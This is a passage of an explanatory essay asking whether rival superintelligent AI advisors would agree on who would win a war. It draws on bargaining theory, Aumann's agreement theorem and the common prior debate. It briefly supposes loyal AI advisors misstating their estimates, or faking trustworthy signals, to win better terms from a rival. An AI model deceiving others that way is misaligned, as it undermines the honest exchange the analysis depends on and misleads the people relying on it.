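# Would rival superintelligent AI advisors agree on who would win a war?

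## How disagreement about who would win can cause a war

Disagreement about relative military strength is one of the standard explanations for war. For example, two governments quarrel over a province, and each believes it would probably win a war. Each therefore demands more than the other will concede, and they fight. If this explains some wars, bringing the two governments' estimates together beforehand would have prevented those wars, but not wars with other causes.

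Advanced AI might bring the estimates closer together. A superintelligent advisor would be an AI system that forecasts and plans far better than the best humans and serves one government loyally. If two rival governments each had an equally capable advisor, the advisors might still disagree about the odds. They would know different secrets, they might begin from different assumptions, and each would be working for a government that wants the best terms it can get. How close their estimates would have to be depends on how disagreement causes war, and political scientists have a simple model of that.

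### The puzzle of costly war

War kills people and destroys property, and governments know this before they start. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) is the standard statement of the puzzle this creates. Whatever division of the disputed territory a war ends in, both sides would have done better to agree to that division at the start and save the lives and money. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two governments failed to find a settlement that both preferred to fighting. It is not enough that each wanted the territory, or even that each thought the gains would outweigh the losses. Fearon considers only leaders who reason well and act for the state as a whole, since war is easier to explain when leaders enjoy the gains and other people do the dying.

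Most of the field now takes the bargaining approach to explaining war, which has replaced an older approach in widely used textbooks. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes the older approach as looking for a motive, such as territory or status, and treating it as a sufficient explanation. In the bargaining approach, a conflict of interest is necessary for war but not sufficient, and greater power gets a state better terms without making war more likely.

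Fearon illustrates the puzzle with two parties and $100. They can keep the money if they agree on how to split it, or they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each party. Neither should accept less than that, but both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. Under those splits, each party gets between $30 and $70, and this $40 range equals the combined cost of fighting.

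The general version replaces the dollars with a prize of total value 1. State A wins a war with probability p, state B wins with probability 1 − p, and the winner takes everything. War costs A an amount c_A and costs B an amount c_B, both measured as fractions of the prize. A's expected return from war is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A = p − c_A,

so A will reject any peaceful share smaller than p − c_A. B's expected return is 1 − p − c_B. If A receives a share x in a settlement, B keeps 1 − x, and B prefers this to war as long as x is less than p + c_B. Every share for A between p − c_A and p + c_B therefore suits both sides better than fighting. Political scientists call this interval the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B whatever the value of p, so a range exists between equals and also between a giant and a dwarf. Even a state that is certain to lose has something to bargain with,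 as Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, points out. If p is 1 and c_A is 0.1, B can still hope to keep up to a tenth of the prize, because A would have to spend that much to take it by force.

The costs of war in this model, c_A and c_B, are measured relative to how much each state values what is in dispute. They are high for two states that care little about a disputed rock, even if a war over it would do hardly any damage, and low for two states fighting over something they regard as priceless, even if the war would be terrible.

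Fearon's result needs a few assumptions, which he considers mild. The governments must recognise that A's chance of winning has some true value, even if neither knows it. They must not enjoy risk for its own sake. The prize must also be divisible, or the two sides must be able to compensate each other for it. The Spanish throne looks indivisible, and a dispute over which prince should take it set off the Franco-Prussian War. But states can sometimes compensate each other with money, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have apparently allocated construction contracts by lottery instead of fighting over them. Fearon suspects that when states can't make such arrangements, the reason is usually domestic politics and not the nature of the prize. Slantchev adds that keeping the peace must not be too expensive. If a settlement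 holds only as long as both sides keep up enormous armies, a war may cost less in the long run.

### When the two sides' estimates differ

So far both governments have known p. In practice each has to estimate it. Let p_A be A's estimate of the chance that A would win, and let p_B be B's estimate of the same thing, the chance that A would win. A now demands a share of at least p_A − c_A, and B will concede at most p_B + c_B. If A's minimum is above B's maximum, no division satisfies both. That happens when

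p_A − p_B > c_A + c_B.

In words, disagreement rules out every deal when the gap between the estimates is larger than the combined costs of war.

Suppose war would cost each side 0.1, A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, and B puts A's chance at 0.4. A will accept no share below 0.6, and B will concede no more than 0.5. No deal is possible because the gap between their estimates, 0.3, exceeds their combined costs, 0.2. If both sides instead believed A's chance was 0.55, any share for A between 0.45 and 0.65 would leave both better off than war. The table adds a case of mild optimism and a case in which each side rates its own chances lower than its opponent does.

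| A's estimate of A's chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 | Range 0.20 wide |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | Range 0.05 wide |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | No deal |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.65 | Range 0.35 wide |

Mutual optimism means that the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one. If A puts its chance at 0.60 and B puts A's chance at 0.45, B gives itself 0.55, and the total is 1.15. A deal is still possible because the excess of 0.15 is less than the 0.2 the two sides would lose by fighting. Slantchev reserves the term for optimism strong enough to rule out any deal, but the looser meaning is more convenient for asking how much optimism it takes to do that.

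A peaceful deal is possible if the advisors' estimates of each side's chance of winning are close relative to the costs of war. If war would cost each side half the value of the prize, the combined costs equal the prize's full value, and no disagreement about the probability of winning is large enough to rule out a deal. In a limited war that would cost each side 2% of the prize's value, a gap of five percentage points is enough to rule one out. Gaps too small to rule out a deal still matter because they narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, making it easier for clumsy negotiators to miss.

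### Blainey's claim and Fearon's revision

The idea that wars come from disagreement about power is older than the algebra used to model it. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued for it in *The Causes of War* (1973), after surveying several centuries of conflicts. Fearon quotes his thesis that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." When the book appeared, Kirkus Reviews quoted his description of war as "a dispute about measurements". For Blainey, peace comes when the combatants roughly agree on what the measurements are. In *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the 2025 edition, Lehmann cites Vladimir Putin's expectations at the start of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a classic case of the unjustified optimism Blainey had in mind.

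Slantchev describes how fighting can settle a disagreement about who would win. The outcomes of battles depend on the real strengths of the two armies, not on what either government has announced. A side that keeps losing lowers its estimate of its chances and then its minimum demand, until there are again settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Most wars end this way, with both sides still able to fight. On this account, war is partly a very destructive way to measure relative strength, and the hope is that superintelligent advisors could provide the same information before a war starts.

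Blainey's formula is looser than the condition above. Two governments can both expect to win and still settle, if war would be destructive enough. A government that gives itself only a 40 per cent chance of winning may fight if its opponent puts that chance at 10 per cent. Fearon's deeper complaint was that Blainey had not explained how sensible people come to disagree. Blainey attributed mutual optimism largely to moods, patriotic fervour and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. Fearon lists that kind of emotional bias as one possible source of conflicting estimates. Another is the complexity of war, which can lead analysts in two capitals to draw different conclusions from the same technologies and tactics. The third is private information, meaning facts relevant to a war that only one side has, such as the quality of its troops, its plans, or what an ally has promised.

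Of these, Fearon thinks only private information could make fully rational leaders disagree. He follows the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held in 1968 that two rational agents with the same information should assign the same probabilities. This is a strict standard for human governments, and Fearon grants that it is entirely plausible for them to disagree because of complexity alone. The standard seems more natural for superintelligent advisors, which would presumably be free of patriotic moods and handle complexity far better than a general staff does. If Harsanyi was right, their estimates would differ mainly because of private information.

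A small example shows how it does so. Suppose A has built an air-defence system that nobody has yet used in battle. If the system works, A would win a war with probability 0.8; if it is faulty, with probability 0.3. Both advisors start by giving the system an even chance of working. This starting probability, assigned before taking the evidence into account, is their prior, and since they share it they have a common prior. A's engineers then run a secret trial, which a working system would pass 80 per cent of the time and a faulty one 20 per cent of the time. The system passes. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives A's advisor a new probability that the system works:

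(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

A's chance of winning is 0.8 if the system works and 0.3 if it is faulty. A's advisor now has a posterior probability of 0.8 that the system works, so it puts A's overall chance of winning at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7. Meanwhile, B's spies have obtained a maintenance report that is four times as likely to exist if the system is faulty as if it works. B's advisor therefore gives the system only a 0.2 chance of working and puts A's overall chance of winning at 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4.

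These are the estimates that left no deal, though neither advisor has made a mistake. If they pooled the trial result and the maintenance report, the evidence would cancel (assuming the two are independent), and both advisors would return to even odds on the system and put A's chance of winning at 0.55. The deals between 0.45 and 0.65 would then be possible again. In Slantchev's version of the disagreement condition, the gap between the two estimates is the difference in how likely each side thinks it is that A is strong (here 0.6) multiplied by the difference A's strength would make to its chance of winning (here 0.5), which gives 0.3. An untested weapon that might prove decisive makes the second number large, so even a modest disagreement about whether it works can be dangerous.

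Suppose instead that both advisors have seen both the trial and the report, but A's advisor initially gave the system a 0.8 chance of working and B's advisor gave it 0.2. The evidence still cancels out, so neither advisor changes its mind about the system, and their estimates are again 0.7 and 0.4. This time they have no information left to share. Harsanyi's principle rules this case out by assumption, and whether anything else rules it out is a separate question.

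Governments that stand to lose by fighting have a reason to reveal what they know, so private information alone does not explain a war. Fearon argues that they also have reasons to mislead. A weak state that can pass for a strong one gets better terms, so its rival discounts its claims of strength. A strong state may hide its strength because proving it would help the enemy prepare. Fearon reduces rational explanations for war to two mechanisms. The first is private information combined with these incentives to misrepresent it. The second is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself to keep a deal once its power has grown. The commitment problem can lead to war even when everyone agrees about who would win.

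Fearon's main historical case of disagreement about power is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought Russia was almost certain to win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. If "almost certain" means 0.9, the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 1.4, so a peaceful settlement would have been impossible unless the combined costs of war came to at least 0.4 of what was at stake. Japan had better information. It knew what a decade of reform had done for its largely untested army, and its intelligence service had clearly identified Russian weaknesses in the region. Most of the historians Fearon consulted thought Japan would have compromised if Russia had been willing to. But the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese announcement that Japan's army was better than it looked.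 The case fits the theory well, but when Fearon wrote, nobody had fully worked out how hiding one's capabilities produces disagreement about power, and he called the link only plausible.

### The argument for convergence

People who write about AI have drawn an optimistic conclusion from this theory. In a June 2017 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant wrote that "sufficiently rational agents will never go to war", because they would agree on the likely outcome and divide the resources accordingly. Another replied by citing Fearon's point that rivals on the edge of war have good reasons for secrecy. A third added that superintelligences able to find trustworthy ways of communicating would also find ways of faking them. The first participant proposed that a side with a hidden advantage could submit it to an inspection on terms fixed beforehand, and the other side would bind itself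 to concede more if the advantage proved real. On this view, the AIs ultimately "should agree on all questions of fact and disagree only on values".

The AIs in that discussion bargain for themselves and can make their promises binding by rebuilding themselves or building a joint successor. Advisors to governments could not do any of this without their governments' consent, so in their case the argument has to rely more on forecasting.

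1. Each advisor reasons well. It updates on its evidence by Bayes's rule, without bias, and can cope with the complexity of a war.
2. The two advisors have a common prior.
3. Their estimates of who would win become common knowledge: both advisors know the two estimates, both know that both know them, and so on without end.
4. Therefore the two estimates are the same.
5. Therefore disagreement about who would win no longer hides the bargaining range, and this cause of war disappears.

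The step to equal estimates rests on a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976 and that Fearon mentions in a footnote. The argument is attractive because only the estimates need to be common knowledge, so the advisors would not have to share the evidence behind them. In the air-defence example, A's advisor might hear the figure 0.4, infer that B had seen evidence about as strong as the secret trial but pointing the other way, and move to 0.55 without learning about the maintenance report. B's advisor could reason the same way from A's 0.7. But each would first have to believe that the other's figure was honest, and a loyal advisor has a motive to misstate it.

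The last step also assumes that governments act on their advisors' advice, and that each knows roughly how much cost the other is willing to bear. The advisors' estimates do not have to be exactly equal, however. With combined costs of 0.2, estimates of 0.57 and 0.53 would leave a range of deals almost as wide as if the advisors had agreed. A false premise therefore defeats the argument only if it can keep the estimates further apart than the combined costs of war.

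## What the agreement theorem proves

The argument for convergence depends on a theorem that Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree*. When two people start from the same prior and then learn different things, the probabilities they end up giving to an event, such as state A defeating state B in a war, must be equal if those probabilities are common knowledge between them. The proof is trivial once the definitions are in place, but the definitions are demanding. Even two advisors who satisfy them can agree on a probability far from the one they would reach by sharing everything they knew.

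### Information partitions and common knowledge

In this framework, a state of the world is a complete description of everything relevant, including the quality of both armies, their plans, and what each side has found out. Only one state is true, and the two sides usually cannot identify it. Each side's information partition divides the states into groups. The side knows which group contains the true state but cannot tell the states within that group apart. The side estimates A's chance of winning as the fraction of the group's prior probability that belongs to states in which A wins.

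Partitions also let us check whether an event is common knowledge without working through the endless series of "both know that both know". *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) defines a set of states as self-evident if, whenever the true state is in the set, both sides know that it is, so neither considers any state outside the set possible. An event is common knowledge if the true state belongs to a self-evident set and the event holds in every state of that set.

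Suppose both advisors' estimates of A's chance of winning are common knowledge, and A's advisor puts it at 0.6. The proof takes the smallest self-evident set that contains the true state. This set consists of whole groups from A's partition, and A's estimate is 0.6 in each of them. A's chance of winning, given only that the true state is in the set, is an average of these estimates, so it is also 0.6. The set also consists of whole groups from B's partition, and B's estimate is the same in each of them. By the same averaging, B's estimate must equal A's chance of winning given the whole set, which is 0.6.

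Without a common prior, the two advisors could assign A different chances of winning given the whole set, and the proof would fail. Without common knowledge, the two sides' groups might not fit into the same set. The proof also shows that the estimate they agree on is the one an outsider would make knowing only what is common knowledge. Each advisor may still have secrets, but they no longer move its estimate away from the outsider's.

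Two sides can know each other's estimates and still disagree if those estimates are not common knowledge. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, w, x, y and z, which can be recast as a war between A and B. A wins in w and z, and the true state is w. A can tell only whether the state is in {w, x} or {y, z}, and B can tell only whether it is z. A puts its chance of winning at 1/2, because it wins in one state of each pair. B puts A's chance at 1/3, because B cannot distinguish w, x and y, and of those A wins only in w. B knows A's estimate because it is 1/2 in every state, and A knows B's because it is 1/3 in both w and x. But the estimates are not common knowledge, because B thinks the state might be y, and in y, A would not know whether B's estimate was 1/3 or 1.

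The theorem also assumes that each side knows the other's partition. B's advisor must know what A's advisor would conclude in every possible state, though not what A's spies have actually found. Aumann argues that this involves no loss of generality, because a full description of a state already includes how each person got their information. The assumption is still demanding for rivals, as his example of a coin with an unknown bias shows. Two people consider every bias equally likely, and each has seen one toss. One saw heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3; the other saw tails and puts it at 1/3. Because each knows the other has seen one toss, they can infer each other's results when they exchange figures, and both move to 1/2.

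Now suppose each person has seen four tosses, and one saw three heads while the other saw one. Their estimates are again 2/3 and 1/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, the other's estimate might rest on a single toss, so each has some reason to give more weight to their own evidence. Further exchanges will still bring their estimates together, but only because they also share a prior about how many tosses each was likely to see. Rival advisors would similarly need a shared prior about the quality of each other's intelligence services.

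### A war with six possible states

Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, apply the framework to war. Countries A and B watch a third party's war in which a new weapon appears, and each considers how the weapon would affect a war between them. They draw different conclusions because they have different military histories, planners and advisers. Fey and Ramsay treat all these differences as differences in information and represent them by two partitions of six equally likely states. A would win in states 1 and 2, and B would win in the other four.

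| State | Winner | States A cannot tell apart | A's estimate of A's chance | States B cannot tell apart | B's estimate of A's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 1, 3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | A | 2, 6 | 1/2 | 2, 5, 6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | B | 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1, 3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | B | 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | B | 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 2, 5, 6 | 1/3 |
| 6 | B | 2, 6 | 1/2 | 2, 5, 6 | 1/3 |

The true state is 2. A cannot tell it from state 6, so A puts its own chance of winning at 1/2. B cannot tell it from states 5 or 6, so B puts A's chance at 1/3. Both countries reason perfectly from the same prior, and both know what happened in the third party's war. The theorem does not apply because B does not know A's estimate. B cannot rule out state 5, in which A would be sure of losing.

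If war would cost each side 0.05 of what is at stake, this gap is enough to prevent a settlement. A will accept no share below 0.45, and B will concede no more than about 0.38. Suppose A now announces its estimate and B believes it. In the table, A's estimate is 1/2 only in states 2 and 6, so B can rule out state 5. That leaves states 2 and 6, and B's estimate rises to 1/2. The set containing these two states is now self-evident, and the estimates are common knowledge. Both sides now prefer any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55 to war.

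They have agreed on even odds although A is in fact certain to win, and neither has made a mistake. Even if they had shared all their information instead of a single number, they could not have told state 2 from state 6, and 1/2 would still have been the right estimate. The advisors agree about what the evidence supports, but a war could still surprise both of them.

Shared evidence can push estimates further apart. Suppose that before either country announces anything, both learn that the state is not 6. A is left with state 2 and becomes certain that it would win. B is left with states 2 and 5 and moves to 1/2. The gap between their estimates grows from 1/6 to 1/2. Fey and Ramsay also construct a case in which two countries start with equal estimates and diverge after learning the same fact. Two governments that looked at the same satellite photographs, or watched the same foreign war,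 might therefore disagree more afterwards, even with ideal advisors. In both cases they would agree if they then exchanged estimates honestly.

### How talking produces agreement

One announcement was enough in the six-state war, but a conversation may need many more. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), the economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis restate a result they first proved in 1982. Two people with a common prior take turns announcing their current estimates. After each announcement, the listener discards the states in which the speaker would have given a different figure. If there are finitely many states, the discarding eventually stops. From then on neither person changes their estimate, the estimates are common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

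An announcement can carry information even when it repeats an earlier one. In the war with states w, x, y and z, A first announces 1/2. B learns nothing from this, because A would announce the same in every state. B then announces 1/3, which rules out z. When A announces 1/2 again, B can rule out y, because if the state had been y, A would have known it once z was ruled out and would have announced 0. B's estimate rises to 1/2, and A and B agree.

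Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two perfectly rational people can keep stating the same two conflicting probabilities for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. In 2023 they proved that any finite sequence of probabilities could open a rational conversation, except that when one person announces 0 or 1, the other must agree at once. In one example, both people say 1/4 for two rounds and then settle on 3/4. A government that read a transcript of its advisor's talks with a rival's advisor therefore could not conclude from a long deadlock that one of them was biased. It also could not assume that matching probabilities in the early rounds were final.

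How long such a conversation might take is a separate question. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, began with the conjecture that it might be absurdly long, which would explain why honest and rational people disagree in practice. The proof came out the other way. Two people with a common prior who take turns announcing their estimates will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

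1 / (δε²)

messages. For example, if the combined costs of war are 0.2, two advisors that agree to within 0.1 leave at least half of the bargaining range. To reach that point with 95 per cent probability, they need at most 1/(0.05 × 0.1²) = 2,000 messages, which two AI systems could exchange very quickly.

The bound does not depend on how much each side knows, because new information moves an estimate, on average, towards 0 or 1, which raises its expected square. As long as the probability that the advisors' estimates differ by more than ε is at least δ, each message raises this expected square by more than δε². Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the expected square cannot exceed 1, and there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

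The advisors can also send short messages instead of exact estimates. Aaronson imagines a bystander who shares their prior and hears the conversation but has no private evidence. At each turn an advisor says only whether its estimate is well above the bystander's, well below it, or close to it. This takes two bits, and the number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²). For a fixed probability of success, agreement to within ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much intelligence each side has. Announcing estimates sometimes takes nearly that long, as in a case Aaronson constructs where every message settles one disagreement and creates another of the same size.

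If A's advisor announces an estimate of 0.7, it should expect the next estimate from B's advisor to be 0.7 on average. B's advisor may have evidence that makes its new estimate higher or lower, but A's advisor has already allowed for that possibility in reaching 0.7. In haggling, by contrast, a negotiator who names a price expects the other side to move only part of the way towards it. As Aaronson remarks, people in real arguments seldom expect to convince their opponents or to be convinced.

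This result is limited because the probability of agreement, 1 − δ, comes from the advisors' shared prior. It measures how likely they themselves think they are to agree. If the true state is one that both had considered extremely unlikely, they might disagree for much longer. A war fought with unprecedented weapons could be such a case.

The other limit is computation, because an ideal Bayesian has to track every possible state and there are far too many. Aaronson designed a procedure that uses sampling to imitate the ideal conversation. The work it requires does not grow with the advisors' knowledge, but grows exponentially in 1/ε⁶ (and faster still as δ shrinks). For agreement to within 0.1, the exponent is on the order of a million, which no physical computer could handle. Aaronson calls the procedure impractical and expects that others can improve it considerably. *Tractable Agreement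 Protocols* (2024) instead replaces perfect Bayesian reasoning with forms of calibration that real algorithms can achieve.

### Agreement without shared knowledge

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, shows one to each advisor, and asks both for the probability that the coins match. Each advisor says 1/2, whatever it has seen. The estimates are equal and common knowledge, and repeating them reveals nothing. If the advisors told each other whether they had seen heads or tails, they would know the answer for certain. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, use an equivalent example to show that two ideal reasoners can immediately agree on an estimate that is far from the one their combined information supports.

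War plans can have the same structure. Suppose A has secretly chosen to attack in the north or the south, B has secretly placed its reserves in the north or the south, and A will win only if it attacks where the reserves are not. If each side was equally likely to choose either place, both advisors put A's chance of winning at 1/2, even though the two sets of orders together determine the winner.

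For the purpose of avoiding war, this kind of agreement is good enough. With combined costs of 0.2, split equally, both sides would accept any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6. If they revealed their plans and the outcome became certain, the available deals would be far more favourable to one side, but there would be no greater reason to fight. The drawback is that the agreement is fragile. Suppose B's spies learned where A would attack, and both deployments were by then fixed. If B's reserves were in the right place, B's estimate of A's chance would fall to 0 while A's stayed at 1/2. B would then concede at most 0.1, A would still demand at least 0.4, and no deal would be possible. (If the reserves were in the wrong place, B's estimate would rise to 1 and B would concede more than before, so a deal would still exist.)

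Perfectly symmetrical cases like the coins are rare. The forum review *We Can't Disagree Forever*, which discusses the 1982 proof, illustrates this with dice. Two people each roll a fair die in secret and estimate the chance that they rolled the same number. Both say 1/6, so neither learns anything from the other. Now make the dice slightly unfair, giving each face a different probability, from 16.4 to 17.0 per cent. Someone who has rolled a six now says 17.0 per cent, and the listener can work out the roll from the figure. This works only if the figures are precise, because most rolls would produce the same announcement if the figures were rounded to whole percentages. An advisor with secrets to keep can therefore give away its evidence by stating a sufficiently precise estimate.

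When two sides may have used the same source, they can also agree on a different answer from the one they would reach by sharing everything they know. In another example from *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a coin has a 90 per cent bias towards either heads or tails, with even odds on which. Someone tosses it twice, and each of two people sees one of the tosses, chosen at random. Neither knows which toss the other saw. Both see heads, so each thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the bias is towards heads. One of them announces this figure, and the other moves to about 94 per cent. The right answer is 90 per cent if they saw the same toss and about 99 per cent if they saw different ones, but they agree on 94 without finding out which is true. Rival advisors would face the same difficulty if they could not tell whether they had relied on the same intercepted message or on two different ones.

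Agreement does imply accuracy when the two sides' pieces of evidence are substitutes, meaning that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. The two coins are the opposite case, because seeing one doesn't help you judge whether they match unless you have already seen the other, and then you know the answer. In the air-defence example, A's secret trial and B's maintenance report are substitutes, because both are evidence about whether the same system works. If the report is as reliable as the trial, either one alone reduces the expected squared error in estimating whether the system works from 0.25 to 0.16, and adding the other reduces it only to about 0.12.

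Frongillo and colleagues require this pattern of diminishing returns to hold both for the evidence as a whole and after any partial disclosure by either side. They prove that under this condition, any conversation that brings two people close to agreement also brings them close to the estimate they would reach by sharing everything. Once close to agreement, they stay fairly close as the conversation continues. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) extends the link between agreement and shared information to conversations among several people.

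The guarantee is loose, however. If ε is a quarter of the average squared gap between the two estimates, each estimate's average squared distance from the fully informed one is at most 10ε^(1/3). To guarantee a typical distance of at most 0.1, the estimates would have to agree to within about 0.00006. That is the worst case, and much looser agreement may be enough with ordinary evidence, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing about the accuracy of two estimates as close as 0.57 and 0.53. Whether military evidence usually consists of substitutes depends on what the secrets are about. Two reports on the readiness of the same army probably are substitutes, but an attack plan and the plan to meet it may not be.

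### When common knowledge is only approximate

Governments rarely have common knowledge of anything important, because messages go astray and officials doubt whether their counterparts have understood them. The theorem is still relevant to war because its conclusion weakens gradually as such doubt grows.

A person p-believes something if they give it a probability of at least p. Common p-belief is the counterpart of common knowledge, and it means roughly that both people p-believe something, both p-believe that both do, and so on. Pacuit and Yang state a theorem that Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proved and Zvika Neeman later sharpened. If two people share a prior and their estimates are common p-belief, the estimates differ by at most 1 − p. When p is 1, the estimates must be equal, which is Aumann's result.

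In the six-state war, before anyone speaks, A's estimate is 1/2 and B's is 1/3. This pair occurs in states 2 and 6. In either state, A is certain that the state is one of those two, while B gives them a combined probability of 2/3. The estimates are therefore common 2/3-belief, so they can differ by at most 1/3. They actually differ by 1/6.

For bargaining, this means a deal exists whenever 1 − p is no larger than the combined costs of war. If those costs total 20 per cent of the prize, common belief at the 80 per cent level is enough. If a limited war would cost each side 2 per cent of the prize, the required level is 96 per cent.

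Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, measure closeness to common knowledge with two separate numbers. They consider a set of states and a claim about the two estimates, such as that A's is 0.6 and B's is 0.5. The number δ limits how far the set differs from one that each side could recognise using its own information. The number ε limits the proportion of the set in which the claim is false. If both numbers are zero, the claim is common knowledge. Otherwise the two estimates differ by at most

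(2δ + ε) / (1 + δ),

provided that 3δ + 2ε is no more than 1. When δ and ε are both 0.05, the largest possible gap is about 0.14. The two approaches are closely related, and the authors show how to convert each into the other. Theirs also covers problems with a continuous range of possible states, to which the earlier theorems did not extend.

The results also apply when estimates are known only as ranges. If two advisors share a prior, and it is common knowledge that each one's estimate lies within a certain range, the ranges must overlap. For example, if it is common knowledge that A's advisor puts A's chance of winning between 0.6 and 0.8, and that B's advisor puts it between 0.2 and 0.5, the advisors cannot share a prior. Governments could therefore learn something by exchanging ranges without revealing exact figures.

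In the same paper, Pawlowitsch and colleagues consider conversations over a noisy channel, where every announced estimate contains some random error. They find an upper limit on the disagreement that remains after an endless exchange. For a war that A either wins or loses, errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 leave a typical gap of at most 0.1. Errors four times as large would double that limit, though the real gaps may be much smaller. The result assumes that both sides understand the distribution of the errors, and it doesn't cover figures that one side has distorted to get better terms.

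All of these bounds assume a common prior. If the two advisors in the air-defence example had started from different priors, their estimates could have remained at 0.7 and 0.4 even after becoming common knowledge.

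## Whether equally able reasoners must share a prior

Bayes's rule fixes how far evidence should move a probability, but not where the probability should start. It multiplies the old odds on a hypothesis by how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The two advisors who gave A's air-defence system prior chances of 0.8 and 0.2 started with odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 4. The successful trial is four times as likely if the system works than if it doesn't, so if both advisors see it, their odds become 16 to 1 and 1 to 1, or probabilities of 0.94 and 0.5. If no more evidence arrives, they can disagree forever without either having made a mistake in reasoning.

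A more capable advisor finds more evidence and makes fewer mistakes in working out what it implies, but it still has to start from some prior, so greater ability does not obviously lead advisors to the same one. Equal ability would guarantee a shared prior only if rationality required one particular prior. Even if their priors differed, a long run of shared evidence might bring their conclusions together. Economists call the assumption that everyone shares a prior the common prior assumption, and they have argued about it since Harsanyi relied on it in the 1960s.

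### Differences in belief as differences in information

Harsanyi's case for the assumption can be set out in four steps.

1. A fully rational reasoner's probabilities depend only on its information and the rules of rational inference.
2. Those rules leave no room for choice. For any body of information, they fix one probability for each event.
3. Two fully rational reasoners with the same information therefore assign the same probabilities.
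4. Now take away everything that either has learned. Both have the same information, namely none, so they assign the same probabilities. These are their common prior.

The argument for a shared prior depends mostly on the claim that the rules leave no room for choice. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, reports that Harsanyi offered criteria for finding the one rational prior, including simplicity and the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that one has no reason to distinguish. A lottery is a favourable case, since anyone who knows there are a thousand tickets can work out the chance of winning. But as Hédoin points out, the calculation depends on believing that the draw is fair, and two people may disagree about that.

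In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), the economist Faruk Gul criticized the idea of a stage before anyone has learned anything. He considered two interpretations. If the stage really happened in the past, the parties had beliefs then, but nothing in Bayesian reasoning makes those beliefs equal. If it never happened, the model describes only what the parties now believe about the world and each other. The prior is then a by-product of the notation, and it is hard to see what assuming a common one would mean.

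Aumann replied in the same year with a theorem that if people with the same information always have the same probabilities, and revise them by Bayes's rule, then they have a common prior. The prior stage can be hypothetical, because axiomatic arguments often depend on situations that never existed. If two people held different priors at some earlier date, they must already have learned different things, and one can imagine a still earlier stage at which they agreed. Hédoin objects that the theorem's first condition just restates the common prior assumption, so the theorem cannot persuade anyone who doubts that assumption. On Hédoin's most charitable reading, Aumann was defending a policy for economists, who try to explain behaviour by what people know. That policy may be good, but it is not evidence about what two machines will believe.

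For AI advisors, the prior stage can be an actual moment, after training ends and before the government gives the system any secrets. Engineers could then ask it for A's chance of winning and record the answer. This removes most of Gul's worry that the prior is meaningless, but not the other worry, that nothing makes two systems give the same answer. Aumann would presumably reply that the systems already had different information because they had read different things in training. That is partly right, since a system can learn about war by reading campaign histories. But the makers also choose the network's design, the random numbers it starts from, the tasks they reward, and the human raters whose approval shapes its answers. Two makers could use identical texts and differ in all of these. Such choices could change the odds a system gives without being evidence about the war.

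Later work gives the common prior a meaning that requires no earlier stage. *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Morris, 2020) restates a result from Morris's 1991 thesis. When there are finitely many possibilities, people's present beliefs fit a common prior exactly when there is no bet they would all accept. The payments in such a bet must never add up to more than zero. Each person must expect not to lose, whatever their private information, and someone must in some case expect to gain. Two advisors with no private information who give the air-defence system chances of 0.8 and 0.2 of working would accept such a bet, so they have no common prior. If the more doubtful advisor pays the other 1 when the system works and receives 1 when it is faulty, each expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Under a shared prior, their expected gains would add up to zero.

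In *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, Bonanno and Nehring (1996) also characterise versions of the assumption that need no prior stage. In *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, Hellman and Pintér (2025) extend Morris's test to infinitely many possibilities. They find cases that pass the test even though no probability distribution, or set of distributions, can represent what the parties have in common. They suggest the term "consistent beliefs" instead of "common prior".

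The two governments could not find out whether their advisors share a prior by questioning them. An inspector might ask each advisor for its estimate, then for its view of the other's estimate, then for its view of the other's view, and so on. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, proved that if the advisors' priors rule out the same states, their answers to any finite number of these questions will also fit some model in which they share a prior. Only common knowledge, which involves infinitely many levels, can show that their priors differ.

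### How a reasoner came by its prior

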